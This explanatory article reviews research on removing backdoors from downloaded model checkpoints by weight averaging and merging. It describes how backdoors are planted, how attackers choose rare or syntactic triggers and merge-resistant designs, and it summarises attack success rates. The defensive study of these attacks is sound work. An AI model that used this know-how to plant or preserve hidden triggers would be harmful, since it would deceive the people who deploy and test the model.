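# Model merging and weight averaging as a repair for backdoored checkpoints

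## Backdoored checkpoints and how models are merged

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Model merging combines the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) of several trained models into one model of the same size, with no further training. Researchers studied the two separately until *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) reported that merging a backdoored text model with others of its kind usually weakens the backdoor, even if nobody knows the trigger.

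That result matters most to somebody who downloads a model from a stranger. Companies and hobbyists take a general-purpose model, fine-tune it (train it further) for a particular job, and publish the result as a checkpoint, a saved set of weights that anyone can load. The largest public collection, Hugging Face's Hub, held 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing where models come from. A user who downloads a sentiment classifier from the Hub may also get a model card, the page on which the uploader describes the model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found cards for 67% of the 1.86 million models they examined in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. The card of a derivative model was on average about half as long as the card of the model it came from, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with wording such as "automatically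 generated". More than 60% of Hub models have no documented ancestor, according to a count quoted in *modelDNA*. When an uploader does name one, the Hub does not verify it.

The user has the weights but no training data, no record of the training procedure, no known trigger to test and no particular reason to suspect one. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) assume a defender in the same position, who chooses the merging rule and its settings but does not know whether any of the models is backdoored. Most defences need more than this. Arora and colleagues compared merging with four established defences. Two need the training data, one needs a set of clean validation examples, and one needs a second language model to pick out odd words in the input.

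### What a backdoor does, and why testing misses it

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) gave an early example in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. They altered the weights of BERT, a Google language model that many text classifiers started from, so that the backdoor survived the victim's own fine-tuning. After the victim trained the model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, inserting a rare string such as "cf" flipped the classification. The classifier gave one test sentence complaining of a "lifeless movie" a 0.10% probability of being positive, which rose to 100% when "cf" was inserted before "lifeless".

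Two measurements describe such a model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that it gets right. The attack success rate, or ASR, is

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\text{triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

Testers normally build triggered inputs from examples whose true label differs from the attacker's target, so that a correct answer cannot count as a successful attack. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2), a standard set of sentences from film reviews, Kurita and colleagues' untampered classifier had a clean accuracy of 92.9%. The version carrying their main attack had an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 93.1%, so anyone choosing between the two by clean accuracy would have picked the backdoored one.

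Ordinary testing misses the backdoor because ordinary test sets do not contain the trigger, and attackers choose the trigger with that in mind. A common word would activate the backdoor on unrelated text and reveal it. Further fine-tuning would also tend to overwrite a backdoor tied to a common word, whereas a rare word hardly appears in the new training data, so its internal representation barely changes. Users cannot try every possible trigger either, because attackers have used inserted words, whole sentences, a particular grammatical template, patterns of synonym choice and, in images, a small patch (the one used by Pawlak and colleagues covers 1% of the pixels).

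Even an untampered classifier has an ASR, because some of its ordinary errors favour the attacker. In Kurita and colleagues' test, it mislabelled 4.2% of triggered sentences this way. This rate is the clean-model floor, and a repair is unlikely to get below it. The floor can be high. For one attack that uses words already associated with the target label, Arora and colleagues measured 41.4% on SST-2 in a model with no backdoor. An ASR of 45% would therefore be close to a complete repair against that attack, though it would be a bad result against "cf".

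Backdoors get into checkpoints by two routes. In data poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and changes their labels to the desired one, so that the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. In weight poisoning, the attacker edits a trained model's weights directly. The uploader may not be the attacker, since, as Arora and colleagues point out, people can train on a poisoned public dataset and publish the result in good faith.

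### Base models, siblings and task vectors

Fine-tuning nearly always starts from a base model, a pretrained model whose developer has already done the expensive part of the training. One base model can have many derivatives. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 over several generations. Some were fine-tunes and many were compressed copies. Two checkpoints fine-tuned from the same base model are called siblings, and any checkpoint that goes into a merge is called a parent of that merge.

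What fine-tuning did to a base model is easy to write down. Let $\theta_0$ be the base model's weights, strung out as one long vector, and $\theta_i$ the weights of checkpoint $i$. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named the difference the task vector:

$$\tau_i=\theta_i-\theta_0$$

Adding $\tau_i$ to the base model recovers the fine-tuned model. Other arithmetic on task vectors also works. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, computed the task vector and subtracted it from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of fluency.

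Pawlak and colleagues apply the same idea to attacks. Their backdoor vector is the difference between a backdoored model and a clean model trained on the same task,

$$b=\theta_{\text{backdoored}}-\theta_{\text{clean}}$$

and it follows that the task vector of a backdoored checkpoint is the task vector of its clean twin plus $b$. The user cannot compute $b$, having no clean twin to subtract. As a way of thinking about merging it is still useful, because it splits the download into a part worth keeping and a part to get rid of. Two further terms belong here. A shared backdoor is one that two or more parents carry, so that the same trigger works on each. An inherent trigger exploits a weakness that the base model already had: anyone can download the base model's weights, and an attacker can search them for a pattern that already pushes the model towards the desired answer.

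### The merging rules

The simplest rule is weight averaging. For $n$ parents,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\theta_i$$

which takes each weight in turn and replaces it with its mean across the parents. Arora and colleagues use this rule for most of their experiments.

Task arithmetic starts from the base model and adds scaled task vectors:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\tau_i$$

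The factor $\lambda_i$ is the merging coefficient of parent $i$. Weight averaging is the special case where every coefficient is $1/n$. The choice of coefficient matters a good deal for a repair because it scales the backdoor vector inside a parent's task vector along with the rest of that vector. People usually tune the coefficients on held-out data; without any, they customarily use 0.4 for every parent. That is a little below the 0.5 used when averaging two parents, but four times the 0.1 used when averaging ten.

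Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, joins two parents along an arc instead of a straight line. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, trace it to a 1985 paper by Ken Shoemake, who worked in computer graphics. With $\Omega$ the angle between the two weight vectors and $t$ the position along the arc, from 0 at the first parent to 1 at the second,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\frac{\theta_1\,\sin\big((1-t)\,\Omega\big)+\theta_2\,\sin(t\,\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}$$

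SLERP is meant to preserve vector length. The mean of two equally long vectors is shorter than either unless they point the same way; at right angles, it keeps only 71% of the length. Halfway along the arc, SLERP gives the plain mean divided by $\cos(\Omega/2)$, which lengthens it without changing its direction. Practitioners mostly apply SLERP layer by layer. Siblings usually stay close to their base model, so the angle $\Omega$ between them is small and SLERP barely lengthens the mean. Goddard and colleagues merged a medical model with a chat model, both from Llama 2 7B, by linear and by spherical interpolation, and the two results were within half a percentage point of each other on all six benchmarks. SLERP between close siblings therefore probably affects a backdoor much as the mean does.

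Two more elaborate rules recur in the experiments. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) introduced TIES, which keeps only the largest entries of each task vector (the top 20% in the standard recipe). For each weight, it then determines whether the parents' combined movement is up or down and averages only the parents that moved in that direction. Fisher merging takes a weighted average, in which each parent's value for a parameter counts in proportion to an estimate of how strongly that parameter affects the parent's predictions. The estimate requires sample data from each parent's task, which the user of an unknown checkpoint may lack.

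### Why the parents have to be related

All these rules combine each weight in one model with the weight at the same position in another, so the parents need identical architectures. That is not enough, because the hidden units in a layer have no natural order. Shuffling them and rearranging the connecting weights to match doesn't change what the network computes, and a layer of $n$ units allows $n!$ such orderings. Two networks trained from different random starts may both have a unit that responds to negation, but at position 12 in one and position 700 in the other. Averaging the networks would then mix each of these units with an unrelated one. Siblings avoid this problem because they inherit their unit order from the base model.

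They also lie close together. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give a bound on what averaging two models can cost. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, then

$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right)-\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)}{2}\;\le\;\frac{L}{8}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$$

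where $L$ limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change. The possible damage grows with the square of the distance between the parents. Fine-tuning usually moves weights only a little, so siblings tend to sit in one basin, a connected region of low loss, and their average sits there as well. Very high learning rates or very long fine-tuning can push a checkpoint out of it. Methods exist that reorder the units of unrelated networks before averaging, but Goddard and colleagues judged in 2024 that these had nothing like the success of merging from a common start. *Model Merging* (2026), a longer treatment of the theory and algorithms, is blunter: merging arbitrary models is not feasible.

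The user therefore has to find other models fine-tuned from the same base. Popular base models have many. Ilharco and colleagues found 427 compatible checkpoints on the Hub for one T5 model in 2022, and *Model Merging* draws on 27 fine-tunes of Mistral-7B. Missing documentation makes such models harder to identify, but the weights themselves contain evidence of a common lineage. *modelDNA* counts at least ten papers since 2024 with methods for detecting it, even after fine-tuning or merging.

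### Why people merged models before anyone thought of repair

Merging was originally meant to improve accuracy. Researchers normally fine-tuned a model many times with different settings and kept only the best run. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) averaged the weights of the runs instead. It used 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, the best of which classified 80.38% of test images correctly on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. Averaging all 72, a "uniform soup", gave 79.97%. A "greedy soup", which adds models one at a time and keeps each only if accuracy on held-out images does not fall, reached 81.03%. On five altered versions of the test, which included sketches and unusual photographs, both soups beat the best single model by about three percentage points or more. Running a soup takes no more computation than running one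 model, whereas polling 72 models takes 72 times as much. Greedy selection does not protect against backdoors, because it checks only accuracy on clean images, which a competent attacker leaves unchanged.

Merging has since become a routine part of building language models. Song and Zheng's survey describes developers using merging to combine separately trained skills, add languages, restore safety behaviour that fine-tuning had eroded, and give a fast model some of the reasoning ability of a slower one, as Moonshot AI did for Kimi k1.5. By 2024, developers had made thousands of merged models with MergeKit, an open-source library that Goddard and colleagues describe, which can run on a laptop without a graphics processor. Merges are still much rarer on the Hub than other derivatives, by Laufer and colleagues' count.

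Merging strangers' checkpoints also does not reliably produce a better model. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used twelve public checkpoints for each base model, many of them from unconnected uploaders, a selection similar to what our user would face. According to Song and Zheng's summary, the study tried six merging methods on four language models, and only task arithmetic dependably improved performance, while newer methods often caused marked drops. Someone who merges for safety can accept a model that is no better than its parents, but not one that has stopped working, so this evidence favours starting with the simple merging rules.

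### Embedding models and retrievers

An embedding model turns a text or an image into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that similar items lie close together. CLIP is one: it labels a picture by comparing the picture's vector with the vectors of written descriptions and choosing the nearest. A retriever is an embedding model that ranks stored passages against a query, and many search systems depend on one. Writing $f(q)$ and $f(p)$ for the vectors of a query and a passage, the usual score is their cosine similarity,

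$$s(q,p)=\frac{f(q)\cdot f(p)}{\|f(q)\|\,\|f(p)\|}$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training typically uses a contrastive loss. For each query it takes one passage that belongs with it, $p^{+}$, and a number of passages that do not, $p^{-}_{j}$, and computes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,p^{+})/T}}{e^{s(q,p^{+})/T}+\sum_{j}e^{s(q,p^{-}_{j})/T}}$$

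The temperature $T$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes wrong passages that score close to the right one. The loss falls as the right passage's score rises above the others, so the retriever learns to rank passages relative to one another without labelling them. An attacker therefore backdoors the retriever so that a trigger in the query moves a chosen passage towards the top of the ranking. The ASR is then the share of triggered queries for which that passage appears among the first few results.

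## Why averaging weakens a backdoor more than a useful skill

Suppose a user averages $n$ siblings, the first of which carries a backdoor. Its task vector is its clean twin's task vector plus the backdoor vector, $\tau_1=c_1+b$. The other parents bring clean task vectors $c_2$ to $c_n$, and the mean is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i+\frac{1}{n}\,b$$

Only one parent supplies $b$, so a merge of ten keeps a tenth of it. The division by $n$ applies to the clean vectors too, but there are $n$ of them, and siblings that learned the same job overlap. Write each clean vector as $c_i=s+e_i$, where $s$ is the change they all share and $e_i$ is whatever is peculiar to one training run. The $n$ copies of $s$ add up to $ns$, and dividing by $n$ gives $s$ back:

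$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+s+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i+\frac{1}{n}\,b$$

The shared skill keeps its full strength, the peculiarities partly cancel, and the backdoor shrinks to $1/n$ of its size.

How much sibling models share depends on what they learned. Pawlak and colleagues compared the task vectors of CLIP models fine-tuned separately on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.56. At that similarity, the mean of ten equally long vectors keeps about 60% of each vector's length along its original direction, while a backdoor vector unrelated to the others keeps 10%. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on attacking merged models, reports an average similarity of only 0.042 between CLIP models fine-tuned on different tasks. The mean of ten such vectors would keep about 14% of each. Averaging models fine-tuned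 on ten different tasks therefore weakens their useful skills almost as much as the backdoor, so the argument from shared skills favours merging a suspect sentiment classifier with other sentiment classifiers.

Any vector can be written as the sum of two others, so splitting $\tau_1$ into $c_1+b$ needs evidence that $b$ controls what the model does on triggered inputs without affecting ordinary ones. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, tested this on CLIP classifiers that they had backdoored by poisoning 3% of the training data. They fine-tuned each backdoored model further on 2,000 triggered images, took the change in the weights as an estimate of the trigger's direction, and subtracted a scaled copy of it. Across three datasets and three kinds of trigger, the ASR fell from between 91% and 100% to 2% or less, and the models kept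 about 95% or more of their clean accuracy. They also applied the clean and triggered parts separately, and over a wide range of scales each part alone gave nearly the same predictions on its own kind of input as the two together. These results support the split as a description of how CLIP's weights store a backdoor, although the experiment used the trigger, which the user of an unknown checkpoint does not have.

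### From a smaller vector to a different answer

The target label's margin is its score minus the highest score among the other labels. A classifier outputs the label with the highest score, so the attack succeeds on a triggered input when this margin is positive. Cutting $b$ to a third therefore does not cut the ASR to a third.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for illustration only. On some triggered input, clean models give the target label a margin of −4 and the backdoored model gives it +6. If the margin changes linearly with the coefficient $\lambda$ on the backdoor vector, then

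$$m(\lambda)=-4+10\lambda$$

which crosses zero at $\lambda=0.4$. A two-way mean has $\lambda=0.5$ and a margin of +1, so the backdoor survives. In a three-way mean the margin is about −0.7 and the backdoor fails. In a ten-way mean it is −3, close to what a clean model gives.

More generally, if the margin is $-p$ in clean models and $+q$ in the backdoored one, the crossing point is $p/(p+q)$, and the backdoor fails in the mean once $n$ exceeds $1+q/p$. An attacker can raise this threshold by training the backdoor harder, which increases $q$, or by choosing a trigger that already shifts clean models towards the target, which reduces $p$.

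The same reasoning suggests why a useful skill can survive averaging when a backdoor doesn't, even if no sibling shares the skill. Suppose the base model gives the correct label of an ordinary image a margin of −1, and fine-tuning raises it to +5. The margin crosses zero at a coefficient of about 0.17. Fine-tuning often improves on something the base model could already partly do, so many inputs start with a margin near zero. A backdoor has to overturn an answer for which the rest of the input gives good evidence, so its margin starts further below zero.

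Real inputs have different crossing points, and the ASR at a given coefficient is the share of triggered inputs whose crossing point lies below it. If the crossing points are close together, most of the change in ASR will happen over a narrow range of coefficients. Pawlak and colleagues plotted this curve by adding a backdoor vector to a clean CLIP model at increasing scale, up to a scale of 1, which gives the fully backdoored model. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed level, while the ASR rose sharply.

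Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, studied how a trigger raises that margin inside a single backdoored image classifier. They computed the average shift that the trigger causes in the model's features, the internal numbers from which its last layer picks a label. When passed through the last layer, a step in that direction raised the target label's score a good deal and the other labels' scores very little. The last layer is linear, so half the shift gives half the increase, as in the margin example. However, they did not merge any models, so they did not test whether the features themselves shift in proportion to the merging coefficient.

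### Measurements on CLIP image encoders

Zhang and colleagues took four existing attacks that use a patch as the trigger and put each into a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. They then merged each model with five clean ones trained to recognise cars, scenes, satellite images, traffic signs and pets. The table gives the ASR before merging and under three merging rules. Task arithmetic used a coefficient of 0.3 for every parent. AdaMerging learns a separate coefficient for each layer from unlabelled images.

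| Attack | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean-model floor) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| BadNets: a fixed patch | 100% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| LabelConsistent: poisoned images keep their correct labels | 89.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| TrojanNN: an optimised patch | 100% | 8.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| Dynamic Backdoor: a patch optimised during fine-tuning | 100% | 20.9% | 12.9% | 28.3% |

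According to the paper's introduction, every existing attack has a success rate below 20% after merging. That limit is slightly too low, since Dynamic Backdoor passed 20% under two of these rules and reached 25% under task arithmetic when the backdoored model's task was ImageNet100, a 100-class photograph set. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its optimised patch may have some effect even on a model without the backdoor, which corresponds to a smaller $p$ in the margin example.

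The useful skills held up much better than the backdoor at the same coefficient. CLIP averaged 59.1% accuracy over the six tasks before fine-tuning, and a merge of six clean models averaged 76.5%. The tasks have almost nothing in common, so each skill, like the backdoor, was present at roughly 0.3 of its trained strength. The difference between the skills and the backdoor therefore fits the argument about starting points better than the argument about shared skills.

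Zhang and colleagues also looked at what happens to the images along the way. People who fine-tune CLIP for merging usually leave its text side frozen, so the vectors of the class names stay where they are and only the image's vector can move. The team computed the vectors of triggered images while varying the coefficient on the backdoored parent. At a coefficient of 1 the vectors formed a tight cluster in the region that belongs to the target class. As the coefficient fell, each vector moved away from the cluster along a fairly regular path between its two end positions. At 0, the vectors were scattered according to what the pictures actually showed. Zhang and colleagues call this feature interpolation. It accounts for the failure of ordinary attacks, whose designers only made sure that triggered images land in the target region at a coefficient of 1. (*BadMerging* goes on to build an attack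 that holds them there at 0 as well.)

Pawlak and colleagues tested the case closest to a repair, in which all the parents do the same job. They merged one CLIP model carrying a fixed-patch backdoor with nine clean models, using a coefficient of 0.1 for each, which gives a plain average. The ASR was 0.20% on CIFAR-100 and 0.26% on ImageNet100, close to the 0.18% and 0.28% that Zhang and colleagues got from merges with no backdoored parent, so little or nothing of the attack was left. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 89.7% with or without the backdoored parent. The ASR was just as low with a larger image encoder. With ConvNeXt, an encoder of a different design, it was 1.1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.2% on ImageNet100.

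With six parents at a coefficient of 0.2, the fixed patch's attack success rate on CIFAR-100 was still only 0.25% when all six did the same task. It was 2.0% when the five clean parents came from the other tasks that Zhang and colleagues had used. The rate was 100% before merging, and Zhang and colleagues measured 5.0% for the same six tasks at 0.3. Together, these results suggest that the crossing point is above 0.3 for roughly 95% of triggered images. The comparison is loose, because the two teams trained their own models and Pawlak and colleagues' 2.0% varied by 1.6 points between runs.

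If the gap between 0.25% and 2.0% at the same coefficient is more than noise, it suggests that same-task siblings do more than dilute $b$. A small patch leaves most of the image intact, so siblings trained on the same task add evidence for the correct label, which lowers the target's margin. Siblings trained on traffic signs or pets add much less. The gap is far wider for triggers designed to survive merging.

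### How far the linear account holds

Both the margin example and feature interpolation assume that a model halfway between two siblings behaves roughly halfway between them. This is not guaranteed, because neural networks are not linear in their weights. Pawlak and colleagues list this assumption among their limitations. They add that whether it holds depends on the size of the model and the amount of pretraining, and that they tested only CLIP-like image models.

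Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, who split the suspect task vector in the same way, derive a limit on the error. They start from an observation known as Cross-Task Linearity: when one interpolates between two models fine-tuned from the same base, the features at each layer come out close to the interpolation of the two models' own features. Let $f(\theta)$ be the features that weights $\theta$ produce for some input, and $H$ an upper limit on how sharply they curve along the line between the models. Then

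$$\big\|f\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1+\alpha\theta_2\big)-(1-\alpha)f(\theta_1)-\alpha f(\theta_2)\big\|\;\le\;\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,H\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$$

As with the loss of an averaged model, the possible error in a linear prediction grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance between the parents. It also scales with $\alpha(1-\alpha)/2$. A mean of $n$ models, one of them backdoored, lies on the line from the average of the clean parents to the backdoored one, at $\alpha=1/n$, so this factor is 0.125 for a two-way mean, 0.111 for a three-way mean and 0.045 for a ten-way mean. Linear predictions are therefore least reliable for merges of two or three models, where the margin in the example was also closest to zero. This calculation can't show whether a single clean sibling is enough, so that has to be measured.

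*On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) provides a more direct test. It used language models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical or financial advice. Each model gave bad answers in the field it was trained on and misaligned answers to unrelated general questions. Both faults are unwanted behaviours stored in one task vector, though neither is a backdoor because neither needs a trigger. The models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the base weights unchanged and learns a compact update to add to them. Zhou and Rodolà mixed each update with one from a harmless model, rescaled to the same size.

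For the medical version of Qwen2.5-14B, keeping 75% of the bad update preserved 51% of the general misalignment, keeping 60% preserved 10%, and keeping half preserved 1%. The behaviour had almost disappeared while half the update remained, as it would if most answers had a crossing point somewhat above one half. When the other parent was a second misaligned model, trained in the other field, between 83% and 96% of the general misalignment remained at every mixing weight tested. Changes that both parents share add up again in the merge, even harmful ones such as a shared backdoor.

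The two faults also faded at different rates. At the setting that preserved 10% of the general misalignment, 37% of the bad medical advice, the trained fault, remained. Across four models and seven mixing weights, the trained fault persisted more than the general one by a statistically significant amount in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the reverse never happened. The merge multiplies the whole update by one number, so that number alone cannot predict how much of each behaviour will remain. The margin account allows for this, because different behaviours can have different crossing points, but it does not predict what those points are. Someone who merges a suspect model, tests it for one kind of misbehaviour and finds none may therefore still have another kind in the model.

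The $1/n$ argument also depends on the merging rule. Task arithmetic often uses a fixed coefficient, and Zhang and colleagues give 0.3 as the standard value, regardless of the number of models. A backdoor vector from one parent then keeps 0.3 of its strength, and adding clean siblings doesn't dilute it further. A fixed coefficient makes sense for parents with unrelated skills, because averaging twenty of them would leave little of each skill. But if ten parents share a skill, a coefficient of 0.3 applies the shared change at three times its trained strength. The plain mean is better for repairing a checkpoint with same-task siblings. In Zhang and colleagues' same-task experiments with the plain mean, the ASR of the existing attacks dropped quickly to zero as they added models.

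### Diluting training data can have the opposite effect

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where mixing clean examples into poisoned training data strengthens a backdoor, even though mixing in clean weights weakens it.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user who gave his name as Michael. The answers were bare lists of numbers with no German in them. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of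 steps still produced no German, so the longer training did not cause the change. With the total held at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked when 30% of them were written under the German instruction and disappeared when all of them were.

A small classifier of handwritten digits behaved similarly. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them all as 7, and trained the classifier on these and on correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The patch then made the classifier read 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7s. After they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, that share rose to 60.5%. The patch worked almost every time on the digits 0 to 4 in both cases, so the clean data here spread an existing backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

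Their explanation is that poisoned examples on their own are ambiguous. Every one of them contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name), so training cannot tell which of the two goes with the hidden trait. It tends to credit the task, which is the larger feature and needs a smaller change in the weights. The trait then does not appear in ordinary conversation, where nobody is asking for lists of numbers. Clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, the fraction of the trait that appears on triggered prompts is

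$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

Here $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, and $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative constants $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. With unrelated clean data ($q=0$), it stays at 3%. The experimental result matched this last prediction, as replacing the clean number lists with general instructions produced no German at all. The formula fails in another respect, because enough poisoned data sometimes taught the trait without clean data. The language-model experiments cover two small models and, with one exception, only LoRA fine-tuning.

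Weight averaging involves no examples and no training, so it cannot reassign a behaviour from the task to the trigger. It only rescales a backdoor vector that an earlier training run has already fixed. However, the size of that vector cannot be inferred from the share of poisoned data in the training set. A checkpoint trained on mostly clean data may carry a stronger backdoor than one trained on poison alone. A team that pooled the training data of several sibling models to train a new one, instead of averaging their weights, might strengthen the backdoor it hoped to dilute.

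## Tests on text classifiers and language models

The first tests of merging as a repair used text models. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Base on four datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, OLID contains tweets to classify as offensive or not, AG News contains news items to sort into four subjects, and QNLI contains pairs of a question and a sentence, where the model decides whether the sentence answers the question. To make each backdoored model, the team poisoned 20% of the training examples and trained for three epochs, or passes through the data. The merging used neither the training data nor any knowledge of the trigger.

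The tests used five attacks. BadNet inserts one, three or five rare strings such as "cf" at random places in the text. InsertSent adds a sentence, which for SST-2 was "I watched this movie". The Syntactic attack rephrases the input to fit an uncommon grammatical template that opens with a subordinate clause. LWS (learnable word substitution) replaces words with synonyms in a pattern that a second model learns. BITE rewrites the input to include several words associated with the target label.

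The table gives the ASR on SST-2, where the target label was "negative". "Five backdoored" is the plain mean of the five attacked models, one per attack, and "all six" adds a clean model. Since the floors differ so much, the last column shows how much of each backdoor's own effect survived the six-model merge, worked out as

$$\text{effect left}=\frac{\text{ASR after merging}-\text{floor}}{\text{ASR before merging}-\text{floor}}$$

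| Attack | Before merging | One clean partner | Five backdoored | All six | Clean-model floor | Effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100.0% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% | 4% |
| InsertSent | 100.0% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% | under 1% |
| Syntactic | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% | 3% |
| LWS | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% | 14% |
| BITE | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% | 15% |

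After a merge with one clean model, the rare-word triggers still worked more than half the time. In the six-model merge, their attack success rate was about four points above the floor. Merging did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, which was 92.9% for the merged model and between 91.9% and 92.8% for the backdoored models.

Most of BITE's 47.5% ASR comes from its high floor, the rate the attack reaches without a backdoor. Over several rounds, the attack adds words that already go with the target label, and any sentiment classifier counts them as ordinary evidence for "negative". The rewriting can also change the meaning. In one of the paper's samples, a sentence praising a film "when it hits its mark" becomes one with the phrase "even after it misses its mark", and a human reader might also call the new version less positive. Merging cannot remove that part of the ASR. The backdoor added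 40 points to the floor, and the six-model merge removed 34 of them. LWS remained further above its floor, at 10.5 points.

### The number of partners and their cleanliness

The six-model merge has more parents than the pair, but five of the six are backdoored. Each of the five has its own trigger, so each backdoor is present in only one parent, and the 1/n argument applies to it as if the other parents were clean.

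The "five backdoored" column shows that the number of partners mattered more here than whether they were clean. Four backdoored partners gave a lower ASR than one clean partner against every attack, with a gap of 42 points on rare words. Adding the clean model lowered the rare-word ASR by another 4.6 points, but it also made the merge larger. Isolating the effect of clean parents at that size would require a comparison with a merge of one backdoored model and five clean SST-2 siblings, which Arora and colleagues did not report.

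Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, give a cleaner comparison because each model always has one partner. They averaged pairs of RoBERTa-large models, a larger relative of BERT, trained on SST-2 with 20% poisoning. They paired each backdoored model with either a clean model or one with a different backdoor. The table shows the ASR of the attack named in each row.

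| Attack tested | Clean partner | BadNet partner | InsertSent partner | Syntactic partner | LWS partner | Clean-model floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 39.3% | – | 56.3% | 63.9% | 74.0% | 4.1% |
| InsertSent | 5.5% | 7.4% | – | 12.5% | 15.1% | 2.2% |
| Syntactic | 24.9% | 29.0% | 28.5% | – | 41.7% | 16.5% |
| LWS | 43.3% | 50.3% | 43.3% | 60.5% | – | 12.8% |

The clean partner did best or tied for best in every row, so cleanliness matters when there is only one partner. The LWS model was the worst partner in all three rows where it appears, possibly because every backdoored model here had the same target label. The LWS model was trained on oddly chosen synonyms and may have learned that any strange vocabulary means "negative". It would then lean somewhat toward "negative" when it saw a rare word it had never seen before. If so, two backdoors with different triggers can still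 overlap a little.

Four of the five authors also worked on the 2024 paper, so this re-test is not an independent replication. As in the earlier work, two models were often too few. Li and colleagues report that weight averaging usually requires three to six.

### Partners from other sources

All these partner models had been trained on the same SST-2 sentences. Someone repairing a downloaded model would more often find models trained for the same task on other data, so Arora and colleagues trained clean sentiment classifiers on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon reviews and averaged them with the backdoored SST-2 models.

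Merging the backdoored model with a single clean model trained on other reviews worked poorly against the rare-word attack. The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.5% with the IMDB model, 84.8% with the Yelp model and 78.0% with the Amazon model, compared with 59.3% with a clean model trained on SST-2. Adding two of the three models lowered the ASR to between 22.3% and 53.8%, and adding all three lowered it to 13.1%, with a clean accuracy of 91.1%. This four-model merge did about as well against the rare-word attack as the six-model merge, but worse against the Syntactic attack, with an ASR of 30.1% compared with 19.2%.

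Against all five attacks, the IMDB model was the weakest single partner and the Amazon model the strongest. That consistency suggests the difference came from the partners rather than the triggers, but the paper does not explain it. Without a trigger to test, a user could not tell which of the three partners was weakest. This is a reason to use several partners even when one clean model is available.

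The experiment closest to a real repair used eight sentiment classifiers from the Hugging Face Hub. All were fine-tuned from BERT-Base, but the researchers didn't know how the uploaders had trained them. Judging by their names, several were trained on tweets and one on poems. The researchers merged each of the 28 pairs with each backdoored SST-2 model. The ASR fell substantially across these three-way merges, and against BITE it came close to the floor. These results are encouraging for merging with unvetted models, though the researchers made the backdoored models themselves and drew the test sentences from the same dataset as the training data.

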